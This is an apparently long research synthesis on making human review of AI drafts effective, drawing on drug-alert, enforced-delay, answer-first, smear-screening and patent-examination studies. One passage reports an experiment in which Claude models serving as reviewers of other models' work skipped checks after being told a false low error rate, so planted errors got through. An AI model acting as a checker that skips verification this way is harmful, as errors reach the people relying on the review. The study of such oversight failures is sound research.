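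An organisation would get more from asking reviewers for a fact that it can check. For a letter about a payment, the reviewer could enter the amount shown in the case file, and the software could compare it with the amount in the draft. The software should hide the draft's amount during this step so that the reviewer cannot copy it. Similarly, if a reviewer approves a draft on condition that someone will confirm an address, the software should create that task and hold the letter until somebody has done it.

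### Fewer alerts, chosen by machine learning

Clinicians might take alerts more seriously if most of them were relevant, and some hospitals now use machine learning to choose which prescriptions to question. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* describes one such system, MedGuard, which raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions. Doctors accepted 57% of these alerts, whereas they override between 46% and 96% of alerts from older, rule-based systems. However, accepting a MedGuard alert sometimes meant adding a missing diagnosis to the record without changing the drug, so the 57% partly reflects more complete records. The study also had no comparison group.

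*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that MedAware, a system used at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older system and more than eight times as many changes to prescriptions. The second figure is presumably a rate per alert. If so, MedAware led to only about a twelfth as many changes in total. Many of the missing changes may have been trivial, but with fewer and better alerts, some real errors may also no longer trigger one.

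Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, uses an AI tool that comments on what a clinician has documented about a patient. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), the tool rates each case green, yellow or red. Green requires no action, yellow is advice, and red requires the clinician to review the tool's response before continuing. Limiting the forced review to the cases the tool rates most concerning saves clinicians' attention, but it makes the safeguard depend on the AI's ratings, so a serious mistake rated green will not interrupt the clinician.

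### When a forced decision changed behaviour

Strom's alert differed from the Saudi ones in several ways that probably mattered, including how rarely it appeared. Nearly a thousand clinicians received 194 alerts in six months, or about one for every five clinicians. The Saudi inpatient wards produced more than three alerts for every medication order. Frequency also seems to affect how people feel about a block. One study in the Yale review found that staff accepted its hard stop well and suggested that this was probably because it appeared so seldom.

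The warfarin alert was also specific. It named two drugs with a well-established danger, so the doctor could judge whether that danger applied to the patient. The doctor also had to act on the alert before the order could go through. In the Boston system, by contrast, a prescriber could order the drug immediately by promising to monitor the patient. Most of those who promised monitoring didn't follow through, even though the software let them order the test in the same step.

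Alerts can help without blocking the clinician if they make the right action easier. Rethinking Clinical Trials (2026) reports on the NUDGE-EHR trials, in which pop-ups suggested that doctors take patients off certain drugs and provided a schedule for reducing the dose, instructions for the patient and orders for alternative drugs. Doctors stopped or reduced the drugs 6.5% to 10.4% more than under usual care. However, when the blood pressure alert presented its recommended orders already ticked, doctors later signed only about a third of the orders they had let through.

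A forced decision also needs a quick route for legitimate exceptions. The delays in Philadelphia and in the emergency departments came from cases that the designers hadn't provided for, or had provided for only by sending them to another busy person. But if the route is too easy to use, the hard stop becomes a soft one. The emergency departments' solution partly avoids this conflict by letting people act immediately when waiting is dangerous and keeping the second check for everything else. An organisation that adopts it has to monitor how often people claim an emergency, since they could start doing so just to click through.

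This pattern comes from comparing different hospitals, drugs and decades, so it can't show how much each condition contributed. A trial that varied only how often a hard stop appeared would be more convincing.

### Challenging an order and confirming a draft

A drug alert interrupts a doctor who has already seen the patient and chosen the drug, and who may have information that the software lacks. Someone reviewing an AI draft often starts with no view of their own and takes one from the draft. When a decision is required, the doctor has to reconsider a choice, but such a reviewer has to consider the matter for the first time, which takes longer and is easier to skip.

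Automation bias also leads to opposite errors in the two settings. A doctor who trusts the software too much will obey the alert and drop an order the patient needed, while a reviewer who trusts it too much will approve a bad draft. High override rates in hospitals therefore show doctors rejecting the software's output, while high approval rates for AI drafts show reviewers accepting it. Both can be careless, but a remedy for one may not work for the other. For example, the doctor must give a reason for overriding an alert. The same rule applied to AI drafts would add work for reviewers who disagree with the draft, making approval even easier by comparison.

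An alert also points to a specific problem in a small share of orders, whereas an approval step usually covers every draft and doesn't show where an error might be. Requiring a decision on all 400 letters is like blocking every prescription in the hospital with an "Are you sure?" pop-up, and Strom's results give no reason to expect that to work.

The closest equivalent for AI drafts would be a block triggered only when software finds a specific fault. For example, if a letter states a different payment from the one in the case file, the software could hold the letter until the reviewer corrects the amount or records that the file is out of date. Reviewers would rarely see this block and would know how to resolve it. However, it would catch only errors that software can detect, and organisations ask people to review drafts largely to find the errors that software misses.

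## Experiments with enforced delay and answer-first review

An organisation can push reviewers to form their own view by making them wait, as a minimum review time does, or by hiding the AI's answer until they have given theirs (answer-first review). Researchers call both cognitive forcing functions, meaning steps that interrupt a quick judgement so that the person has to think before going on. Hospitals used such steps before AI, for example a "time-out" before doctors settle on a diagnosis.

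A delay alone doesn't direct reviewers' attention. Having them answer before they see the AI's answer gives them a task and produces a judgement that someone can compare with the AI's. Several experiments have tested these controls, but few have imposed the delay between seeing the AI's answer and accepting it, as a minimum review time does.

### A wait, an answer first, or advice on request

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared both controls in one experiment. They showed 199 online crowd workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. On a quarter of the questions, it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

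In one design, participants saw the AI's suggestion at once. There were also three forcing designs: participants waited 30 seconds while a message was displayed that the AI was processing the image, answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, or saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. A further group had no AI. Each person used two designs and answered a dozen scored questions with each.

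| | Right ingredient chosen when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient chosen, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 57% |

On questions the AI got wrong, people working alone did far better than people who saw its suggestion immediately. The forcing designs closed a little under half of that gap. They also reduced the share of people who chose the AI's wrong ingredient, but only from 64% to 48%.

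The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, but this is weak evidence that they work equally well, because only about 44 people used each one. During the 30-second wait, participants could see the photograph but not the AI's suggestion, so many may have worked out an answer, as Buçinca and colleagues had hoped. The experiment didn't test a locked Approve button, which makes reviewers wait after they have seen the AI's answer.

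The forcing designs improved results on wrong suggestions but not overall, so people probably did slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that, with these designs, people chose the right ingredient on about 67% of the questions the AI got right, compared with about 72% when they saw the suggestion at once. The gap could be chance, but a drop of that size would matter in a queue with few errors. If the same effects held for 400 letters, eight of them wrong, reviewers would catch about 1.5 more wrong letters and mishandle about 20 more good ones.

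Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also said they trusted and liked them slightly less, though those differences were small enough to be due to chance. Across the designs, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. An organisation that picks the review screen its reviewers prefer may therefore pick the one with which they catch the fewest errors.

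Buçinca and colleagues also used a questionnaire to measure how much participants enjoy effortful thinking, and concluded that those who enjoy it gained more. When the suggestion was wrong, these participants went from 2% to 11% correct on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. The others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But the two groups gained about the same amount on finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). A reviewer's job is closer to noticing a wrong suggestion than to choosing a replacement, so the difference between people may matter less in a review queue than the paper's conclusion suggests.

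### More time after the AI has answered

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, came closer to testing a minimum review time. Their participants saw the AI's prediction from the start and could not move on until a set time had passed. The researchers wanted the delay to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. They contrast this design with an earlier study by Park and colleagues (2019), which put the extra time before the prediction.

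In the first experiment, 47 crowd workers predicted whether students would pass a course, using facts such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice cases, they judged 36 students with the AI's prediction on the screen. The time per student was 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and stayed the same within each block of nine students. For eight students, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction, choosing cases where participants should have known enough to notice the error.

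Participants rejected these planted errors 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The fitted trend rises about 15 percentage points over those 15 seconds (95% interval 1.5 to 27 points), so the effect is probably real but could be very small.

The extra time helped only with the planted errors. On the other 28 students, participants disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, however long they had. The AI was also wrong about seven of those students, but Rastogi and colleagues think participants had no knowledge to add to the AI's predictions in those cases. If that's right, a minimum review time helps reviewers catch only the mistakes they are able to recognise.

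Nobody in the experiment worked at their own pace. The set time also seems to have been a maximum, and a pilot had suggested that the task needed at least about 10 seconds. The experiment therefore shows that people follow the AI more when they are hurried. An organisation considering a minimum review time would want to know whether locking the button makes an unhurried person catch more errors, and the experiment doesn't show that.

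### Spending the time where the AI is least sure

Extra time costs money, so Rastogi and colleagues asked where a limited amount would do most good. Let p be the AI's error rate, a the share of its right answers that people accept, and b the share of its wrong answers that they accept. On a yes/no question, people then end up right in a share

(1 − p) × a + p × (1 − b)

of cases. More time helps if it lowers b without lowering a too much, and p determines how much is too much. With an AI that is wrong 40% of the time, a one-point fall in a cancels a fall of 1.5 points in b. With one that is wrong 2% of the time, it cancels a fall of 49 points. (This counts both kinds of mistake equally. Sending back a good letter may cost a few minutes, while sending out a wrong one may cost much more.)

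Nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, but many AI systems can estimate their confidence in each answer. Rastogi and colleagues show that the best policy is to give as much time as possible to low-confidence answers and as little as possible to the others. Their proof assumes that extra time never lowers accuracy on low-confidence answers and never raises it on high-confidence ones.

They tested the policy on 479 crowd workers, who each judged 40 students. Participants had three facts about each student that the AI lacked, so they had something to add.

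| Group | Time per student | Correct when the AI was wrong and had low confidence | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 s | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| AI, equal time | 17.5 s | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| AI, time set at random | 10 or 25 s | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| AI, more time at low confidence | 25 s at low confidence, 10 s at high | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| The same, and told whether confidence was low or high | 25 s at low confidence, 10 s at high | 43.8% | 61.9% |

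The policy made almost no difference by itself. When the AI's prediction was wrong and its confidence was low, people given 25 seconds were right 37.5% of the time if they saw the prediction and 61.8% of the time if they didn't. More time didn't undo the effect of seeing a wrong answer, which is the best evidence here against relying on a minimum review time alone.

Telling people that the AI had low confidence raised the figure to 43.8%. The label alone may have caused the whole increase, since no group saw it without the extra time.

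The policy may also have made people less willing to accept the AI's confident predictions, which were usually right. People whose extra time always fell on doubtful predictions accepted 84% of the confident ones, against 88% in the other groups. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that spending longest on the AI's weakest answers made it look worse than it was. Overall accuracy differed by no more than a percentage point between groups.

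### What people do while they wait

People may spend extra time thinking and still not check an answer independently. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a pattern, seen only among people who relied too heavily on a language model, in which they paused for a long time on the task page, then went to the model's page and typed and deleted text. The study interprets the pause as real thought about whether something was wrong. But these people took their doubts back to the model instead of looking for an outside source. One participant disagreed with the model, discussed the reasons with it and was persuaded.

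A delay can also make people rate an AI's replies more highly. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people write or give advice with the help of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The researchers delayed the start of each reply by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The length of the delay didn't change what people did, such as how often they sent prompts, but people who waited only 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did. Many took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating.

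This experiment had no planted errors, so it doesn't show that people accept more mistakes after a longer wait. It is still a reason to be careful with a message like "AI is processing the image", which Buçinca and colleagues used, because a reviewer who believes the AI took 30 seconds to process a case may feel less need to think about it. An organisation that wants a wait can avoid this by showing the source documents during it and saying that the time is for the reviewer.

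### What a first answer reveals

Answer-first review records the reviewer's own answer before they see the AI's, which an ordinary approval doesn't. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the cases in which the reviewer and the AI start with different answers and one is right.

| | Reviewer keeps own answer | Reviewer switches to the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right, AI wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
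| Reviewer wrong, AI right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

If the reviewer's first answer matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether the reviewer would have deferred to the AI had the answers differed, but the organisation knows that the reviewer reached that answer without seeing the AI's. Careless reviewers are also easier to spot, because someone who types in any answer just to see the AI's will disagree with it on easy items. To fill in the table, the organisation still has to find out which answers were right.

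People who answer first still defer to the AI when they trust it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) asked doctors to diagnose patients from lists of symptoms and laypeople to answer science questions. For each of their 30 problems, participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, learned which answer was correct, and rated their trust in the AI.

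The researchers looked at cases where a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong, doctors switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI was right, they kept their own diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Every participant answered first, so the study can't show how much the procedure helped. Doctors still made both mistakes after answering first, and rejecting a correct diagnosis was more common than accepting a wrong one.

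Srinivasan and Thomason inserted forced pauses when participants reported high trust. This reduced over-reliance, so a pause seems to have some added benefit even for people who have already committed to an answer. When trust was low, showing participants reasons in favour of the AI's answer helped, but slowing them down didn't make them accept more correct advice.

A workplace would struggle to copy this. The system used participants' trust ratings, collected after every problem, to decide when to intervene, and the researchers couldn't predict those ratings well from behaviour alone. Participants also learned the correct answer each time, whereas someone reviewing AI drafts may never find out.

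Answering first also takes work. Choosing between four diagnoses is quick, but answering first for a whole letter would mean writing the letter, which would make the draft pointless. The procedure is practical when the item depends on a small decision, such as whether a claimant qualifies. It can also be used for a single fact, as in the earlier suggestion that reviewers of payment letters enter the amount from the case file before seeing the draft's figure.

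### Compulsory questions about a draft

For longer documents, a designer can show the AI's work and require the reviewer to answer a question about it before giving a verdict. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this with 214 people. Each person reviewed five drafts by GPT-4o, such as an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article, along with the plan the model had followed for each. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

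One group had to say what the AI had assumed at some step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". The questions had no right or wrong answers. Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers scored whether each person identified the error or correctly reported that there was none.

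Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, which is a stronger claim than their results support. The group that answered it missed fewer errors than the group asked what would happen if a step changed, but not significantly fewer than the control group. In a further analysis that allowed for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. The raw averages show the opposite, and the researchers don't resolve the conflict.

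Participants rated the "what if" question as more helpful, although those who answered it missed the most errors.

Of these experiments, this one is the closest to reviewing AI-drafted documents, and it gives little reason to add compulsory questions of this kind. The questions probably helped little because people could answer them from the plan alone, for example by naming an assumption behind step five without checking the plan against the source. In Buçinca's experiment, by contrast, people who answered first had to look at the meal.

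*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists lighter measures, such as an extra click or a disclaimer, as ways to slow people down at critical points. None of the experiments here tested these measures, and experience with hospital override menus suggests that people would soon click through them.

### A false error rate, tested on AI reviewers

How long someone spends checking presumably depends on how often they expect to find a mistake. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested this by giving reviewers a false error rate. Each reviewer was a separate session of Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results apply to pipelines in which one model checks another and are not direct evidence about human reviewers.

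In each session, the reviewing model received a brief with nine figures from the financial reports of three companies. The brief contained either no error or one planted wrong figure. The model could look up lines of the original reports, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine lines therefore took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error (27 ÷ 600).

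In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs were wrong. When the instructions gave the true rate, every review included lookups and no errors got through. When they gave the rate as 3%, the model made 7.2 fewer lookups on average, 29 of 40 reviews included none, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs. Each of these reviews saved about 21 minutes at the stated time values but lost an average of 135 minutes to missed errors.

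The model didn't become worse at recognising errors. It missed them only when it hadn't looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure. An added instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3% claim unverified and then checked nothing.

Given the prices in its instructions, the model was right to skip the check at 3%. The experiment therefore shows a model acting on a calculation from a false premise, which differs from a tired person clicking Approve. Lijo tested one model on one task, with planted errors, and used Claude models for the drafting as well. He fixed the hypotheses before the main run but didn't register them with an outside body.

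Lijo also gives a mathematical model of checking, which helps in working out how long a floor would have to be. Suppose that finding an error, if there is one, takes κ minutes on average, and that the chance of having found it after t minutes is

1 − e^(−t/κ).

If κ is five minutes, a reviewer who searches steadily finds 10% of errors in 30 seconds, 63% in five minutes and 95% in fifteen. A 30-second minimum that suits a photograph of a meal would then do little to help reviewers find errors in a long document, even if they searched for the full 30 seconds.

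The best checking time depends on the error rate p. If a missed error costs c minutes and repairing one costs r, it is

t = κ × ln(p/p₀), where p₀ = κ/(c − r),

and checking isn't worthwhile if p is below p₀. With c at 600 and r at 10, p₀ is 0.85%. A reviewer who knows that 20% of drafts are wrong should check for about 16 minutes, and will let 0.85% of drafts through with an error. One who believes the rate is 2% will stop after about four minutes and let through 8.5%. A floor of 16 minutes could correct for the false belief, but only if the reviewer kept searching for something they didn't expect to find.

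There is less evidence from people. Rastogi and colleagues told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, but the predictions shown in the first experiment were right only 58% of the time. No group was told the true figure, so the effect of the claim is unknown. Lijo cites a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 38 minutes on average, while those with GPT-4 were right 70.6% of the time and took 31 minutes. Either too much trust in the model or a reluctance to check work with little at stake would explain these results.

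Organisations influence these beliefs whenever they tell reviewers how accurate a system is. If the figure comes from a supplier's benchmark and the system does worse on the organisation's own documents, reviewers may check less where they most need to check. An error rate measured on their own queue would be more useful to them, and the organisation has to audit some items carefully to get one.

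### From half an hour to a working day

The experiments with people were short. Buçinca's took about 15 minutes, Rastogi's about half an hour and Ghosh's about an hour, and nobody in them reviewed more than 40 items. That left little time for habituation. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught a much smaller share of dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start. Reviewers who use an enforced wait to think at first may be checking email during it by the two-hundredth item.

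Assistance may also make people less vigilant over time. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people given direct answers came to rely on them more. When the system later made mistakes, they were less able to detect even obvious ones. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, but a half-hour experiment could easily miss such an effect.

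The AI was also wrong far more often than most organisations would tolerate. Its error rate was 25% in the meal experiment, about 40% in the student experiments and around 30% or more in the trust experiments. Three of Ghosh's five tasks contained an error. Only one in fifty of the 400 letters is wrong, and rare errors are easier to miss.

Most participants were crowd workers with no professional stake in the result, except for the doctors in the trust experiments, who numbered 20 in each group. Professionals may know enough to make better use of extra time, since Rastogi's participants benefited only where they could recognise the mistake. But professionals may also have other work waiting and resent the delay more.

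None of these experiments follows professionals who work under a minimum review time for weeks. A useful trial would randomly assign reviewers to an Approve button that is temporarily locked or one that is always available, let both groups otherwise work at their own pace, and plant errors at a realistic rate. It would count good items wrongly rejected as well as errors caught, and record whether people opened the source documents during the wait. It would also need to be large, because if one letter in fifty is wrong, a reviewer has to process 5,000 letters to encounter 100 errors.

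The added time would be easy to measure and may be modest. A 30-second minimum adds nothing for a reviewer who already takes six minutes per letter, but it adds 3 hours and 20 minutes over 400 letters for someone who approves each one instantly. It is still unknown whether that person would read anything while waiting.

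## Cervical smear screening and patent examination: limits on the time per item

Smear screeners in American laboratories and examiners at the US Patent Office have worked for decades under rules about review time. They are professionals who review the same kind of item day after day, so their experience covers some of what the short experiments on enforced delay could not. Screeners have a workload cap and examiners have a budget of hours for each application, but neither group has a minimum review time.

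### The daily maximum for smear screeners

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist searches the slide under a microscope for abnormal cells that are or could become cancerous. Most slides are normal, so a cytotechnologist who barely looks and reports "negative" will usually be right, like a reviewer who clicks Approve on an AI draft without reading it.

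A federal rule, 42 CFR 493.1274, limits each screener to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over no less than an eight-hour workday (eCFR, *Analytic Systems*, current to 14 August 2026). The limit applies to the person's total across all laboratories where they work. Part-time screeners get a proportional share, such as 50 slides for four hours. Laboratories must record how many slides each person examined and how many hours it took.

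The rule forbids laboratories from treating 100 slides as a performance target. A technical supervisor must set a separate limit for each screener, based on that person's measured accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months. The supervisor measures accuracy by having some of the slides the screener called negative examined again, and by comparing the screener's abnormal findings with the supervisor's own reading of the same slides.

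New York State has its own limit. In August 2026 the state's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center, proposed revised standards that would allow at most 80 gynecologic slides in no less than eight hours (Wadsworth Center, 2026).

### An average is not a minimum

Eight hours is 480 minutes, so a screener who examines 100 slides has an average of 4.8 minutes for each. New York's figure gives six minutes. But a screener could glance at 50 slides for ten seconds each, spend over nine minutes on each of the other 50, and still comply with the federal rule.

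The daily cap removes the reward for hurrying. A screener who rushes through 50 slides in an hour can't use the time saved to exceed the limit, and the laboratory can't ask them to. A minimum time per slide can still allow a very high daily total. A 30-second minimum with no cap would allow one person to examine 960 slides in eight hours.

A cap also lets people spend more time on harder slides, whereas a minimum time long enough for a hard slide would waste time on an easy one. An organisation that wants to prevent both instant approvals and impossible workloads needs a short minimum time as well as a cap.

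### A second look at one negative in ten

The cap can't show whether screeners looked properly, so the federal rule also requires a check on their results. A qualified person must re-examine slides from at least 10% of the cases that screeners called negative, and must finish before the laboratory reports those results. The sample must include randomly selected cases and some from patients at higher risk.

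A technical supervisor must confirm every abnormal finding before the laboratory reports it, so a second person checks every false alarm, while nine in ten negatives can be reported after only one person has read them. When a patient is found to have cancer or a serious precursor, the laboratory must also re-examine that patient's negative slides from the previous five years, if it still has them. Each year it must count how many negatives were reclassified as abnormal after a second review and compare each screener's record with the laboratory's overall figures.

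Rechecking accepted items lets an organisation estimate how many errors its reviewers missed. The overstretched team with 400 AI-drafted letters a week approves, on average, 5.6 of the eight wrong ones. If a second reader rechecks a random tenth of the approved letters, about 40 a week, and recognises every error, the rechecks will find about 15 missed errors in 26 weeks. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 150 missed errors. The team caught about 62 in the same period, so its estimated detection rate is roughly 30%. If the team caught 80% of errors, the same rechecks would find only about four.

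The estimate is rough, since the count of 15 errors could easily have been 10 or 20 by chance. If five people share the queue, each will have about three errors in the sample after six months, too few to set individual limits. Individual limits are more practical in smear screening, because abnormal slides are much more common than wrong letters. At six minutes a letter, the recheck also takes four hours a week, a fifth of the hours the overstretched team has.

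For an unbiased estimate, the organisation should use only the random part of the sample, since cases chosen for their high risk contain more errors. It should also hide the original decision where possible. A reader who receives only negative slides knows what the screener concluded, and may be as reluctant to disagree as people are to disagree with an AI. Mixing in some slides that screeners called abnormal would keep the reader from knowing.

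### When a machine chooses where to look

The 100-slide limit dates from a time when screeners searched whole slides unaided. In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved an imaging system called ThinPrep. Its software scans a slide and picks the 22 small areas, called fields of view, most likely to contain abnormal cells. If the screener sees nothing abnormal in those fields, the slide is negative. Otherwise, the screener examines the whole slide.

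The software improved accuracy in the studies submitted for approval. According to Innolitics' *THINPREP (R) IMAGING SYSTEM*, a summary of the FDA's decision, screeners detected 82.0% of slides with at least borderline abnormalities when using it, against 75.6% without it. A productivity study was the basis for a new limit of 200 slides a day. At that pace, a screener has 2.4 minutes per slide, or about 6.5 seconds for each of the 22 fields. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that a competing device, approved five years later, got a limit of 170 slides a day.

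The limit of 200 slides a day didn't account for how many needed a full examination, although 60 such slides take far more work than ten. In 2010 the FDA issued a bulletin on counting imaged slides, and the limit became 100 again, but with slides weighted by the kind of examination. A slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the chosen fields, as one if it gets a full manual examination, and as one and a half if it gets both.

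The American Society of Cytopathology considered even this pace too fast. CAP Today sets out the society's recommendations, which include no more than seven hours of smear screening a day and a laboratory average of no more than 70 weighted slides per screener. The times below assume that screeners divide their day in proportion to the weights.

| Examination | Counts as | Minutes per slide at the federal limit (100 in 8 hours) | Minutes per slide at the Society's average (70 in 7 hours) |
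|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen fields only | 0.5 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Whole slide only | 1.0 | 4.8 | 6 |
| Chosen fields, then whole slide | 1.5 | 7.2 | 9 |

If one slide in five needs both examinations, the federal limit allows about 142 slides a day and the Society's average allows 100. Unlike a plain count, the weights require the laboratory to allow more time per slide on average when more slides need a full examination.

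But the weights may also discourage screeners from examining whole slides, because doing so after checking the fields triples a slide's weight, from 0.5 to 1.5. A screener under pressure to process many slides has a reason to decide that the fields look normal. The Society therefore recommends a full examination of at least 15% of imaged slides, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal findings if that is higher. A screener could meet this quota with easy slides, so missing it is more useful as a warning sign than meeting it is as proof of care.

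Not everyone wanted tighter limits. In *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, presented to a federal advisory committee for the Society's task force, Elsheikh (2012) reported that screeners were by then reading 50–65% of American smears with a computer's help. Commenting to the same committee on behalf of cytotechnologists, Roberson (2012) pointed out that the 100-slide rule predated automated screening and much of their current computer work, and asked for flexibility as technology changed. A limit set in regulation does go out of date, but that could justify lowering it as easily as raising it. Hologic (2021), which makes the imaging system, tells laboratories in its instructions to set individual limits and describes the daily maximum as only an upper limit.

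The same question of how to count the work arises when AI highlights the suspicious parts of a document. If reviewers check only the highlighted passages, the organisation can no longer count each document as fully reviewed. It should record which documents someone read in full, and allow time for full reading.

### Faster screening and missed abnormalities

The case against fast screening rests largely on studies from around 2010. CAP Today cites one by Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who found that raising workloads above 100 slides a day with the ThinPrep system significantly reduced accuracy. Screeners reported abnormalities in 8.3% of cases, down from 10.4%. They worked faster mostly by spending less time on the 22 fields and by examining fewer whole slides.

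The fall is large, a fifth of all abnormal findings, but most of it came from a borderline category, atypical squamous cells, which dropped from 6.7% to 4.9%. Many of these cells turn out to be harmless. High-grade lesions, which matter much more, fell from 0.9% to 0.7%, which could easily be due to chance. The estimated share of abnormal cases that screeners missed rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, a worrying increase but also not statistically conclusive. The study is good evidence that hurried screeners report fewer abnormalities, and weaker evidence that they miss serious disease more often.

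Factors other than workload also affect accuracy. CAP Today's *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy* describes an eight-month study of four cytotechnologists, three of whom found significantly fewer abnormal cases on one day of the week. With several days to compare for each person, one such result could well be chance, but three are less likely to be. A fixed daily limit doesn't adjust for a screener's bad day. Regular rechecks could reveal such a pattern if the laboratory does enough of them.

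According to CAP Today, the Society concluded that higher screening speeds cancel out the accuracy gained from imaging. A laboratory can use imaging to catch more abnormalities or to process more slides, but each extra slide per hour reduces the gain in accuracy. An organisation that gives its reviewers an AI assistant and then raises their quotas also trades accuracy for speed, perhaps without measuring how much accuracy it loses.

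### Patent examiners who get less time after a promotion

Patent examination offers much stronger evidence about time. An examiner reads an application and searches earlier patents and publications (the "prior art") to decide whether the invention is new and not obvious. By law, the Patent Office presumes that an application meets the requirements. An examiner must grant the patent unless they can give reasons for refusing it, and a grant needs almost no written justification, so running out of time favours approval.

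The patent office allots each application a number of hours that depends on the field and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the allotment by roughly 10–15%, on the assumption that more senior examiners work faster.

| Examiner's grade | Hours for compound tools | Hours for artificial intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 |

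In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used these promotions to measure how examiners' work changes when they have less time per application. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012, and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. The table gives the average for each measure and the estimated change between GS-7 and GS-14, holding years of experience constant.

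| Measure | Average | Change from GS-7 to GS-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 67.8% | +10.3 points |
| Obviousness as a share of rejection grounds | 45.4% | −4.6 points |
| Cited prior art that came from the examiner, in granted patents | 54.6% | −2.0 points |
| US patents also granted in both Europe and Japan, where the applicant sought them | 44.2% | −7.0 points |

Without the separate adjustment for experience, the rise in grants was 18.6 points. Refusing an application for obviousness takes the most time, because the examiner usually has to combine several earlier documents to show that the invention was an obvious step. As expected, examiners who needed to save time cut back on these refusals.

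The comparison with Europe and Japan tests whether the extra patents were mistakes or senior examiners had stopped refusing good applications. The European and Japanese offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. As US examiners rose through the grades, the inventions they approved were less likely to be patented at both offices, so the additional grants were probably of below-average quality. This result doesn't prove any particular patent was invalid, and it covers only inventions whose owners applied in all three places.

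In an earlier version of the paper, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) judged quality partly by how often owners renewed their patents and how often later patents cited them. The four-year renewal rate was about 21 points lower for patents granted by examiners at GS-14 than by those at GS-7, but citations rose over an examiner's first two promotions before falling. Both measures reflect commercial or technical value more than legal validity, so the foreign comparison is the better test.

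Frakes and Wasserman calculate that the patent office would grant 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner. They used the larger estimate of the effect on grants, so the true number may be well below that.

### Why this is better evidence than comparing fast and slow reviewers

A fast reviewer may be more skilled than a slow one, or have easier items. A review may also take longer because the reviewer has noticed something wrong, and this problem affects the times in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues too.

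Frakes and Wasserman avoid most of these problems. They compare examiners with themselves, so differences in skill or strictness between people can't explain the result. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a group of examiners in the same field, so a promotion shouldn't bring easier cases. Consistent with this, two characteristics of applications that examiners can't influence, including whether the applicant was a large organisation, changed little after promotion in the middle and upper grades. The office's schedule set the hours, so they didn't depend on anything the examiner had noticed in the application.

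The timing also fits, because grant rates jumped when examiners were promoted and eventually fell again while they stayed at the same grade. After nine or more years at GS-14, examiners' grant rates were over five percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. Their pay kept rising during those years, so higher pay is unlikely to have caused the jumps. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to make better rejections and that each cut in hours sets them back.

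Lemley and Sampat studied 10,000 patent applications filed in a single month and found that more experienced examiners granted more patents. By following individual examiners, Frakes and Wasserman later found that long experience within a grade was associated with fewer grants, and that the shorter time allowed per application after promotion probably explained much of the pattern in the earlier study.

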